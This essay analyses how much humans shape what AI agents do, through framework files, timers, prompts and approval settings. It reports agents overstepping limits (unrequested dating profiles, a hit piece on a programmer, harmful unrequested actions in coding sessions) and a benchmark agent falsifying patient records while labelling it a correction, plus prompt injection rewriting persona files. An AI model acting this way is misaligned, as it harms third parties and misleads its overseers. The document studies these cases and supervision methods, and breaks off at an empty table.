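# Degrees of Human Involvement in What AI Agents Do, and Why "Autonomous or Not" Misleads

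## What an AI agent is and where people enter its work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person writing each one. When an agent does something striking, people tend to ask whether it acted by itself or a human was behind it, and often both are partly true. Early in 2026 Jack Luo, a student in California, set up an agent to explore what it could do. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent then made him a profile on a dating site and screened possible dates, which he had neither directed nor expected, according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

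The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the agents as "autonomously acting on behalf of users". That description fits the creation of the dating profile but not the errand that led to it. To understand such a case, one needs to know something about how an agent runs and where a person's words or choices enter its work.

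### The agent loop

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no standard definition of "agent". They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Because that definition includes independence, anyone who adopts it has partly decided who did what before looking at a case. It is easier to check whether a system uses tools and runs in a loop than whether it works independently.

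Suppose somebody asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* give much the same account of what happens next:

1. The message starts a run. A timer can start one too.
2. The framework, meaning the software around the model, assembles the context: its own base prompt, the agent's standing files, descriptions of what the agent can use, the conversation so far and the new message. Apart from what training left in it, the model has nothing else to go on.
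3. The model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run one named tool with stated parameters. Here it might be a request to read the calendar.
4. The framework checks the request and carries it out. The model itself touches nothing.
5. The calendar entries go back into the context and the model runs again, this time perhaps producing a request to e-mail the dentist.
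6. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply, and the framework saves the record.

People can shape every one of these steps without being present at any of them. Somebody wrote the standing files that step 2 pulls in, perhaps months earlier, and somebody decided whether step 4 waits for a person's approval. If the tool in step 5 fetches a web page or an e-mail, a stranger's words enter the context, and the agent may base its next action on them. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, tool results and remarks a person makes during a run arrive as the same type of message, according to Anthropic's *Agent loop*.

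### Developer, operator, evaluator, outsider

The developer is the company or group that trained the model. It influences everything the agent does, but almost never with a particular act in mind. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent up and runs it, as Luo did. Outsiders are all the other people whose text the agent reads, such as correspondents, people who write web pages, and strangers in a chat channel. In a test, the evaluator is the operator and often writes the outsiders' text as well.

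In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own servers, along with e-mail accounts and a chat server, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Some of the researchers posed as other people. The study calls the developer the "provider", the operator the "owner", and anyone without administrative authority over the agent a "non-owner". The failures it lists include agents obeying non-owners. An agent may therefore be following a human instruction that its operator never gave and would have forbidden.

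The makers of the framework are another party, between the developer and the operator. They write the default files and matter more than one would think.

### OpenClaw and its files

Shapira and colleagues built their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that Luo also used. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, according to *Autoreflection* (2026), and it became popular early the next year. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot; Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* attributes the renaming to trademark trouble with Anthropic. The operator picks a model, and OpenClaw connects it to chat apps, tools, memory and a scheduler. Much of the configuration is plain English in text files, so a reader can see most of the places where people enter the agent's work.

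| Place | What it does | Whose words or choices it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Sets personality, tone and limits | Framework makers, operator, the agent itself |
| AGENTS.md | Gives operating instructions and standing authority | The same |
| Skill file (SKILL.md) | Explains how to use a script | Whoever published the skill |
| Memory files | Carry notes from one session to the next | The agent, condensing what people told it |
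| Heartbeat | Wakes the agent on a timer | Framework makers, operator |
| Tool access | Fixes what the agent can reach and who must agree | Operator, or the makers' defaults |
| Operator's message | Starts or redirects a run | Operator |
| Pages, e-mails, posts | Enter as tool results or messages | Outsiders |

OpenClaw loads a personality file, SOUL.md, into every session. Its makers supply a default version, so an operator who has never opened the file still runs an agent with a personality. OpenClaw's current *SOUL.md template* begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It tells the agent to have opinions, to disagree, and to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. OpenClaw's earlier *SOUL.md* was much looser about public actions and told the agent only to be careful with e-mails, tweets and anything public.

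It can also be unclear who wrote an agent's personality file, SOUL.md. The template ends by inviting the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. OpenClaw also publishes a prompt for operators to paste in, which tells the agent to rewrite SOUL.md with strong opinions and delete every rule that sounds corporate. The model then writes the new text at the operator's request, but the framework's makers wrote the request. *Autoreflection* points out that outsiders can also get an agent to edit its own SOUL.md through prompt injection, which means planting text where the agent will read it and take it for an instruction. A belligerent line in a personality file therefore doesn't prove that the operator wanted the agent to be belligerent.

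A skill is a script plus a plain-language description of how to use it. *VeriGrey* (2026) explains that the agent picks skills at run time by their descriptions. Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, a site for sharing them, and the second most downloaded skill there lets agents find and add more skills on their own. So an operator may never have seen the instructions the agent is following.

Memory has a similar effect over time. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* distinguishes daily logs from MEMORY.md, a curated file of lasting facts and decisions. USER.md holds the operator's preferences, relationships and current projects. Through these files, a remark the operator made in passing three weeks ago can lead to an action today without any recent message. The agent is usually the one that condenses the remark, so the stored version may not match what the operator meant.

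The heartbeat produces much of what looks like initiative. In OpenClaw's earlier documentation, the framework woke the agent every 30 minutes by default (hourly with some Anthropic logins) and sent it a fixed prompt to read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, not revive tasks from earlier chats, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. If the checklist was blank, the framework skipped the run. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model decided what to do, so deleting the file gave the agent more latitude than emptying it.

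OpenClaw's default operating instructions from that period listed work for the agent to do without asking, such as tidying memory files and committing and pushing its own code changes. They also told the agent to get in touch if it had said nothing for more than eight hours. When an agent sends a friendly message at the end of a quiet day, it may be following this rule, which somebody at OpenClaw wrote, even if the operator thinks it missed the company.

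These details change from version to version. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the framework no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md at run time, and a first setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes. Anyone classifying an act needs to know the defaults of the version that was running when it happened.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an agent on an ordinary installation, outside a sealed-off test environment, has full command access by default, with approval prompts switched off. An earlier version of the document called this "YOLO mode" and said it applied "unless you tighten it". Shapira and colleagues note that an agent on a personal machine can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there, which is why they kept their agents on separate servers.

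The remaining entry point is the operator's messages, where most people look first. These range from exact text for the agent to post to only permission to post about anything.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

People who call an act autonomous may mean that nobody told the agent to do it, that nobody approved it, or that nobody was watching. They may also mean only that the agent can work alone for a long time. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

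Whether anybody told the agent to act is a question about where the idea came from. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit human instructions and high scores for operating independently. Routine system checks during heartbeats (runs started by a timer) scored near the top, at 8.0. The score is reasonable in that no human message comes just before such a check, but somebody switched the timer on, and somebody probably asked for the checks. Anthropic also concedes that a human may later review the work of an agent that looks autonomous in this data.

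Whether a person approves an agent's actions depends on the software's settings as well as on what the person does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. So if nobody approved an action in Claude Code, someone had earlier chosen not to be asked, whereas on OpenClaw the operator may simply never have opened the settings.

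People who stop approving an agent's actions may still be watching it. In the same data, users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the model's starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems right, but an interruption proves only that someone was there at that moment. If an hour passes without one, the user may be satisfied with the work or may not be watching.

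How long an agent can work alone is a property of the agent and doesn't show who started a given act. Even running time is easy to misread. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. That same winter, METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that METR's figure measures how hard the task is, not how long the model runs.

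The six agents studied by Shapira and colleagues ran around the clock, but humans initiated most of what they did. The researchers had expected agents to keep working towards a goal by writing themselves to-do lists for the next heartbeat. The agents rarely or never did this, even one instructed to act autonomously, and mostly asked their operators for more detailed directions. Scheduled jobs also failed so often that many apparently autonomous actions happened after a person had restarted something or told the agent to check its e-mail. Six agents on two models from early 2026, with a faulty scheduler for part of the time, are weak evidence about agents in general, but they show that an agent can run continuously and still initiate little of its own work.

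A single act can also be autonomous in one sense but not in another. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* includes a sample instruction for running a company's social media, under which the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days and the agent then posts under standing approval. For a post on day 31, the operator has told the agent to post and set the voice and weekly rhythm, and the agent takes about a minute to write the text. But no person has approved that particular text, and perhaps no person sees it before the public does.

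Halfway through a job, a programming agent might generate a request to delete an old folder nobody had mentioned, and an operator might read it and click "allow". The idea did not come from a person, but a person was watching and approved it. Luo's dating profile is another kind of case. He had told the agent to join platforms but had not asked it to find him a date. According to the Taipei Times, he learned of the screening only once it was under way, and the agent could have filled in the form within a few minutes.

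## Describing the human's part, from command to unprompted action

In January 2026, when Moltbook was new, Scott Alexander wondered on his blog Astral Codex Ten how much of its content came from humans. He supposed that prompting ranged from "Post about whatever you want", through a suggested topic, to text for the agent to post verbatim. He reasoned that it couldn't all be verbatim, because the comments came too fast for people to have written them and his own agent wrote much the same sort of thing as the others when he sent it there. But he warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

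Alexander was thinking of messages, but an operator can also shape a post through a personality file written months earlier or a timer switched on and forgotten. This section therefore extends his range to seven points: dictated text, direct command, topic suggestion, persona setup, goal framing, open permission, and unprompted action, where the human contributes nothing. They differ in what the human supplies, what the agent adds, what trace remains, and how foreseeable the act was.

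Suppose Marta runs an agent with access to her e-mail, her calendar and an account on a review site. One afternoon a restaurant sends a polite e-mail cancelling her table for that evening. Some hours later a one-star review appears: "Cancelled on us three hours before dinner. Rude, careless people. Avoid." The review is the same in every version below, and only Marta's part changes.

### Seven versions of one review

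If Marta types those sentences herself and tells the agent to post them, the review is *dictated text*. She has supplied the act, the target, the verdict and the wording, and the agent logs in and fills in a form. Her message contains the exact text of the review, which is as good a trace of her involvement as one can get, and she knew what would appear.

"Give that place one star and say why" is a *direct command*. Marta has chosen the act, the target and the verdict, but she has left the wording to the agent, including any factual claims. The restaurant's e-mail was polite, so the agent invented "rude", which is probably what the owner will object to. Marta's message stays in the conversation log, where anyone can compare it with the review and see which claims she made. She could foresee a hostile review but not that accusation, though she might have guessed that a model told to justify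 one star would come up with reasons.

Marta might instead have written "Post something about tonight's dinner." With a *topic suggestion* like this, the agent decides what kind of post to write, whom to write about, and whether to be kind. It could have written a wry note about eating toast at home. The log then shows the topic Marta gave but no instruction about what opinion to express. People disagree about such records because some focus on the order to post and others on the lack of any order to attack. Here it was certain that the agent would post something, and reasonable to guess that the post would be hostile.

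Real prompts are harder to sort. A few days after his first post, Alexander searched for prompts that people had admitted to using and found four cases, which he reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*. One operator had asked for something provocative, which leaves the topic open but comes close to specifying a tone. Another had told the agent to go viral, which sets a goal. Four cases are weak evidence of what is typical, especially since people could keep quiet about embarrassing prompts.

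Now suppose Marta asked for nothing that day. Months ago she wrote in the agent's SOUL.md that it has a sharp tongue and never lets a slight pass, and the agent came across a slight during a routine inbox check. In this case, called *persona setup*, Marta gave the agent a disposition, but the agent decided when to act on it, whom to target and what to do.

As *Autoreflection* points out, the file normally sits on the operator's machine, so an investigator can read it. But Shapira and colleagues report that OpenClaw truncates long files, by default at 20,000 characters, so a line near the end may never have reached the model. A new agent also begins with an onboarding script that it is told to delete afterwards.

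Marta could have expected a public argument with some business eventually, even if she could not have predicted which restaurant or what day. Scott Shambaugh, a programmer, took a similar view after an agent with a combative persona file attacked him in a blog post. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he didn't think the agent had gone "that far outside the rails".

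Perhaps Marta had paid a deposit and wrote, "Get our deposit back tonight, it really matters." The agent emails the restaurant twice, gets no answer, and posts the review as leverage. This is *goal framing*, in which the human sets the goal and the pressure to reach it, and the agent chooses the means. The log contains her instruction about the refund but nothing about reviews. Any evidence connecting the two would be in the text the agent generated while working, which may not have been saved.

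Whether such an act is foreseeable depends largely on how many honest ways the agent had to succeed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 test scenarios built around this kind of pressure. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but its database contains only 30, and it has permission to edit the records. An agent running the model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of 25 ineligible patients and labelled the change a data-quality correction. Nobody had told it to falsify anything, but it could not meet the quota without cheating. Li and colleagues describe agents in such cases as deciding independently. That description fits the agent's choice of means, but the falsification served an assigned task, so it wasn't strictly unprompted.

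With *open permission*, Marta gives no task. She leaves the agent running on a timer, logged in to her accounts, with a note that it may do as it likes. It reads her inbox, finds the cancellation and writes the review. No message mentions dinner, but the schedule, the log-ins and the list of permitted tools in the settings show her involvement. She could foresee that the agent would do something, and that with a review account it might post a review, but she could hardly have foreseen this particular one.

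In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents about as much freedom as anyone has given them. They put thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. They opened with the message "Begin", gave each agent standing instructions to carry on with whatever it wanted to do, and used an automatic message to ask it to continue whenever it stopped. The agents stacked blocks, climbed hills and bowled with a rock. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hourly sessions. Anyone who knew the island had cubes and hills could have predicted the stacking and climbing, but not the drawings of a butterfly and a sailboat.

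An example of an *unprompted action* is surprisingly hard to construct, because most candidates belong under another heading. Suppose Marta asks the agent to find a table elsewhere. It books one, confirms it, and then posts the review of the first restaurant. She had not asked for a review or hinted at one, the persona file is bland, and the review could not help with a booking that was already made. Unlike in the open permission case, she also had not invited the agent to find something to do. She supplied only the agent and its access.

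It is hard to prove that nothing prompted the review. An investigator needs the messages, the standing files, the memory and everything else the agent read, because a request could be missing from an incomplete log. Marta could hardly have foreseen the act, but the developer might have if its testing had shown that the model does such things.

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, sets a stricter test for self-direction, which is whether a system still does anything that comes from its internal state once every prompt, timer and outside event is removed. Of the six systems he scored, only Airi passed, a companion program that he discloses is his own. Marta's agent would fail, since her request for a table started the run. But the test concerns what starts an agent running, and the idea for an act can arise long after that. Presgraves makes a similar distinction between timers.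 A timer that makes a program post a quote every hour determines what the program does, whereas one that merely wakes it up does not.

### Why the degrees do not form a ladder

An agent's persona file can affect what it posts more than the message that prompts the post, so the seven are not a scale on which the human matters a little less at each step. If Marta writes "Post something about tonight's dinner" to an agent with a gentle, discreet persona, a hostile review is unlikely. If she sends the same words to an agent with a sharp-tongued persona, the outcome is close to settled before she types.

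In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and, for four of them, changed only SOUL.md. The agent with a contrarian file used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, compared with 11 for an agent with the default file. The setup probably exaggerates the effect. Each persona had only one agent, the message that woke each agent included an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", and the phrases counted include "but" and "however".

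In other experiments, the persona had less influence. The island agents had a file that made them curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, each in a different coding tool, had the file but took up far fewer activities. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) rotated models among personas in simulated social networks. In runs with four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the persona explained 5.6%.

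These studies don't really conflict, because they measured different things: how agents write, what they choose to do, and how much other agents respond to them. On this evidence, a persona file affects an agent's tone strongly and its actions less. Marta's file would do a lot to make a review nasty, but perhaps not much to make the agent write one.

Pressing a model harder also does not reliably make it more likely to act. Li and colleagues wrote two prompts for each scenario, one insisting on the outcome ("We must ensure...") and one that only stated the target and what depended on it. Both are goal framing, since neither asks for falsification, but the insistent version is much closer to a command. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25.0% of runs under the softer wording and 17.5% under the insistent one. That is only ten runs against seven, so it is weak evidence, and eight of the twelve models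 broke the rules more often under the insistent wording. Across all the models, though, there were 30 pairs in which only the softer prompt led to a violation, compared with 50 in which only the insistent one did. If more pressure reliably led to more violations, those 30 would be very rare. One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that a blunt demand triggers a model's training to refuse, while a hint does not.

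Details unrelated to the degree of human involvement can matter more than the degree itself. Two of the scenarios involve nearly the same statistical check, but models cheated in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

In practice, the inputs also combine. The agents that Wilson and colleagues ran had a timer, a persona file, a message at each waking, and a checklist with instructions to find three interesting posts and comment, then write a post of their own if inspired. Each comment was therefore made on command, but its tone came partly from the persona and the choice of thread came largely from the agent, so it makes more sense to classify the parts of an act than the whole.

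Inputs can also contradict one another. The default rules file on those agents listed public posts among the things to ask about first, but the checklist required comments every session and didn't include a step for asking, and the agents commented. A rule against an act in an agent's files is therefore poor evidence that the operator never asked for that act.

Some agents rewrite their own SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but nothing enforced it, and the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared in its file, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Wilson and colleagues withheld write access to prevent this kind of drift. If Marta's agent added the line about slights itself after a week of reading Moltbook, the file would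 look the same as if she had typed it, but it would be wrong to describe her part as persona setup.

Ordinary notes can have a similar effect. One of the island agents misjudged its own jumps and recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. Although no person had told it to stay on the ground, it never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, while other agents repeatedly climbed up by jumping.

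### Influences from nobody in charge

Outsiders and other agents can also shape what an agent does. Alexander noticed an agent on Moltbook whose operator used it to remind his family to pray five times a day. It offered opinions from Islamic jurisprudence in discussions there. Alexander attributed this to the reminders, which had apparently given the agent a persona that nobody wrote.

A second agent, Eudaemon_0, then picked up the first agent's distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off) and brought it up everywhere. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that a messaging app was keeping the first agent's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's context. If so, the idea may not have appeared in any instruction Eudaemon_0's operator had given.

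The place where an agent writes also acts as a prompt. Alexander observed that language models have learned from a great deal of Reddit, so they ought to be good at behaving like Redditors on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site. A review site would work the same way. If Marta's agent opens the restaurant's page and finds forty furious reviews, it will probably write another. Or it may read another agent's post claiming that a bad review gets a deposit back faster than an e-mail does. Marta's degree of involvement is the same in both cases, since she only asked for a refund. But the origin of the act, meaning who or what introduced the idea, is different and needs its own entry.

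### Role-play and real action

Alexander's answer to people who discount an agent's actions as role-play was to look for real causes and real effects, setting aside whether the agent means what it says. If an agent complains on Moltbook about a tedious cryptocurrency project, the questions are whether the project exists and has been going badly, and whether the agent avoids cryptocurrency when given a choice of work the next day. He compared the agent to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, at which point it hardly matters whether he is still acting.

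The restaurant did cancel on Marta, so at least the first sentence of the review has a real cause. If the agent also stops suggesting the place when she wants a table, the complaint is connected to how the agent behaves elsewhere. The owner may lose customers either way. If an agent with a pirate persona denounced a tavern that never existed, the complaint would have no real cause and probably no connection to how the agent behaves elsewhere.

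By this standard, Alexander judged Moltbook "not too real" after its first weekend because agents had founded many religions and movements and abandoned nearly all of them. But the test doesn't show how much a human contributed, since a review dictated by a human also has real causes and effects. Alexander treated prompting as a separate matter. When a human had said exactly what to do, he called the result "order execution" and lost interest in it.

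### The same review under four meanings of "autonomous"

Labeling each of the seven reviews autonomous or not requires knowing more than its degree, because a person can approve or watch any of them. The table below adds what Marta was doing at the time. "Yes" means that the review counts as autonomous by the definition at the top of the column.

| Version | What Marta was doing | Nobody told it to attack | Nobody approved the text | Nobody was watching | It can work alone for hours |
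|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated text | Set her text to go out at 3 a.m. and slept | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct command | Watched it post, with approval prompts off | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Topic suggestion | Read the draft and clicked "allow" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Persona setup | Sat in a meeting, phone off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal framing | Followed on screen, with approval prompts off | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
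| Open permission | Was on a long flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unprompted action | Read the draft and clicked "allow" | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If "autonomous" means that nobody was watching, then the review Marta wrote herself counts as autonomous and the one she never asked for does not. The last column is the same in every row because it describes the agent, not the review. Even a single cell can be disputed. The "yes" for topic suggestion is correct if the act in question is the attack, but it should be "no" if the act is posting about dinner at all.

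### The objection that a human is always behind it

Renstrom (2026), writing for the Boston radio station WBUR, argued that posts on Moltbook are AI-generated but not autonomous, because people register the bots and direct them to certain subjects. Cobus Greyling, of the agent company Kore.ai, went further, saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" in an MIT Technology Review article quoted by Schneier (2026) in *On Moltbook*.

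Taken literally, that is false. Six of the island agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies far higher than one thrown from the ground. Cloos and colleagues, who built the simulator, hadn't known that it allowed this, so nobody could have explicitly directed the agents to do it.

Without the word "explicit", the claim becomes true, because somebody always builds the agent, installs it, connects it to accounts and pays for it. But then it is true of all seven reviews, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Whoever has to classify Marta's review already knew that she had switched the agent on. "The AI did it" has the same problem, since a model produced the action in all seven versions, including the one where it only pasted in her text.

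Renstrom's argument is better than Greyling's because its central premise can be false. Whether a person gave the agent its subject varies from post to post. A person did so for the review that followed Marta's message about dinner, but not for the one that followed the booking.

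## Recording how closely people supervised the agent

A log may show that a person told an agent what to write about without showing whether anybody read the result before it went out. Engineers have rated human control of machines for almost fifty years, usually under the name "autonomy". In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, listed ten levels of computer control. At level 1, the human decides everything and the computer only carries it out. At level 5, the computer picks an action and waits for approval, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At successively higher levels, the computer reports afterwards, reports only if asked, and reports only if it sees fit. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all, and this is the only level that touches on whose idea the job was.

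SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. They run from 0 to 5 and mostly describe what the driver still has to do. At level 2 the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3 the driver takes over when the car signals. At level 4 the driver never has to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as a mapped district, though the passenger in a level 4 taxi still chooses the destination.

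### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take a similar approach to AI agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's builders designed it to work without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. They illustrate all five levels with the same request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

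| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree on a plan and split the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks which literature to pursue | Comment, pause, request changes |
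| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources, data and report format | Supply passwords, sign off on consequential steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and works around obstacles | Read the log, press an emergency off-switch |

The names cause some confusion. An "operator" on this scale drives every step, while the operator of an OpenClaw agent may set it up and leave it unattended. Lassiter and Bent list another five-level scale (tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent) in which the consultant is the AI. Anyone who writes "consultant level" in a record should name the scale.

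Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever sets off an action. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking on it. An agent with a browser, a terminal and the user's files has much more agency, but its autonomy is low if it keeps stopping for feedback.

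In a 2025 paper on describing agents for governance, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel rated autonomy on its own scale, from none to full, alongside three other properties: efficacy (how much the system can change in its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. Efficacy in their sense is close to what Feng and colleagues call agency.

Reuth Mirsky's six levels, L0 to L5, depend more on the agent's skill. Shapira and colleagues explain that an L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a human. They put their own six agents at L2. Those agents are hard to place on the user-role scale because they had unrestricted command access and needed no approval, which suggests level 4 or 5, but kept asking their owners for instructions, which suggests level 3 or lower.

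### Measuring and certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation." Testers choose a set of tasks and a pass mark, and the agent first works alone. If it passes, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, then offers advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The user logs each contribution, and the least help the agent needed to pass determines its level. Showing that an agent belongs at level 1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting from their best guess of the level.

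This procedure fits awkwardly with the definition, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. An agent designed to wait for approval would stall in the first round. But if builders give an agent a stronger model without changing its design, it will need less help and its level may rise.

The results would support an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may run. The builders would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would also run its own private tests. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the builders would have to apply for renewal after a significant change to any of them. An OpenClaw agent could void its certificate by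 installing new skills and rewriting its own SOUL.md.

Even a valid certificate would give only an upper limit on an agent's autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rated 30 deployed agents on a five-level scale of this kind and found that most operate across a range of levels. It placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Users cannot easily steer five of the 30 agents while they work on a request, and only 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone was supervising it at a particular time.

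### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model selects between paths a human wrote; at the third, it selects a tool and its inputs; at the fourth, it determines which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

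They reviewed products, case studies and research, sorted the claimed benefits and harms under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each changes as people give up control. More autonomy can make an agent more useful, but it can also make its mistakes more damaging. An inaccurate model with a simple tool call picks the wrong tool, while in a multi-step agent one error leads to another. Someone who hijacks an agent and extracts private information can use that information to take the user's money or find more victims. They argue that nobody should build an agent that can write and run code beyond preset limits, because it might override human control altogether. They prefer agents that people keep some control over.

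They base this on a reading of the literature and did not count accidents at each level, but the mechanism is plausible. Feng and colleagues partly agree. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but make exceptions for tasks in which a user's interventions make the result worse and for closed environments where the agent can't damage anything outside.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) offers a more general reply. It crosses the five user roles with five levels of agency, which run from reasoning over supplied text to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. In one example, an agent continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It runs with almost no supervision but carries little risk because it cannot alter any official record. The example narrows the claim that risk rises with autonomy,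 but it doesn't refute the call for a ban, because a read-only agent isn't running code beyond preset limits. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is most convincing for unsupervised agents that can take irreversible actions.

### What an approval is worth

Keeping some human control helps only if people use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

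An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The checker became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026.

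Anyone reading a log now needs to know the date and settings. If Claude Code ran a command in September 2026, software may have approved it without any person seeing it. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests treating an agent as more autonomous than its stated level if people approve its actions as a formality. It asks for evidence that reviewers are paying attention: how long each approval took, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless errors that testers have planted. These details are more informative than the score proposed in *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which divides the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions. An agent that must stop at five of 20 such decisions scores 0.25,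 regardless of how carefully the reviewer reads.

*HERA* (2026) contains a good model of a supervision record, because readers can tell from it when a person was in charge and what that person contributed. The paper describes a laboratory agent that takes measurements on quantum devices. In one mode, the agent writes each step and a person runs it. In the other, the agent runs its own steps. The operator grants this second mode with a set phrase and can interrupt a step or withdraw the grant at any time. The paper counts and lists every message the operator sends after the grant as an intervention, "however minor", except for messages repeated because of an outage. Once, the agent resumed only after the operator had judged a leakage acceptable and granted autonomy again.

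### Origin and supervision on one grid

Even a complete supervision record may not show whose idea an act was. Marta dictated one review but was asleep while the agent handled it. She clicked "allow" on another review that she had never asked for. A record therefore needs separate entries for whose idea the act was and how closely someone supervised it.

Anthropic recorded something similar when it reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share in automatic mode was 2.4%. People choose their own mode and may do different work in each, so the gap is weak evidence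 that the checker is safer. But the manual sessions do show that harmful actions nobody explicitly requested can occur when a person is supposed to approve each step.

Published examples of agents originating their own tasks under little supervision are rarer. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent received no explicit task and chose its own inspection and maintenance jobs. The grid below shows this example alongside one from Safin and Balta and two from Anthropic.

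| | A person introduced the idea | The agent introduced the idea |
|---|---|---|
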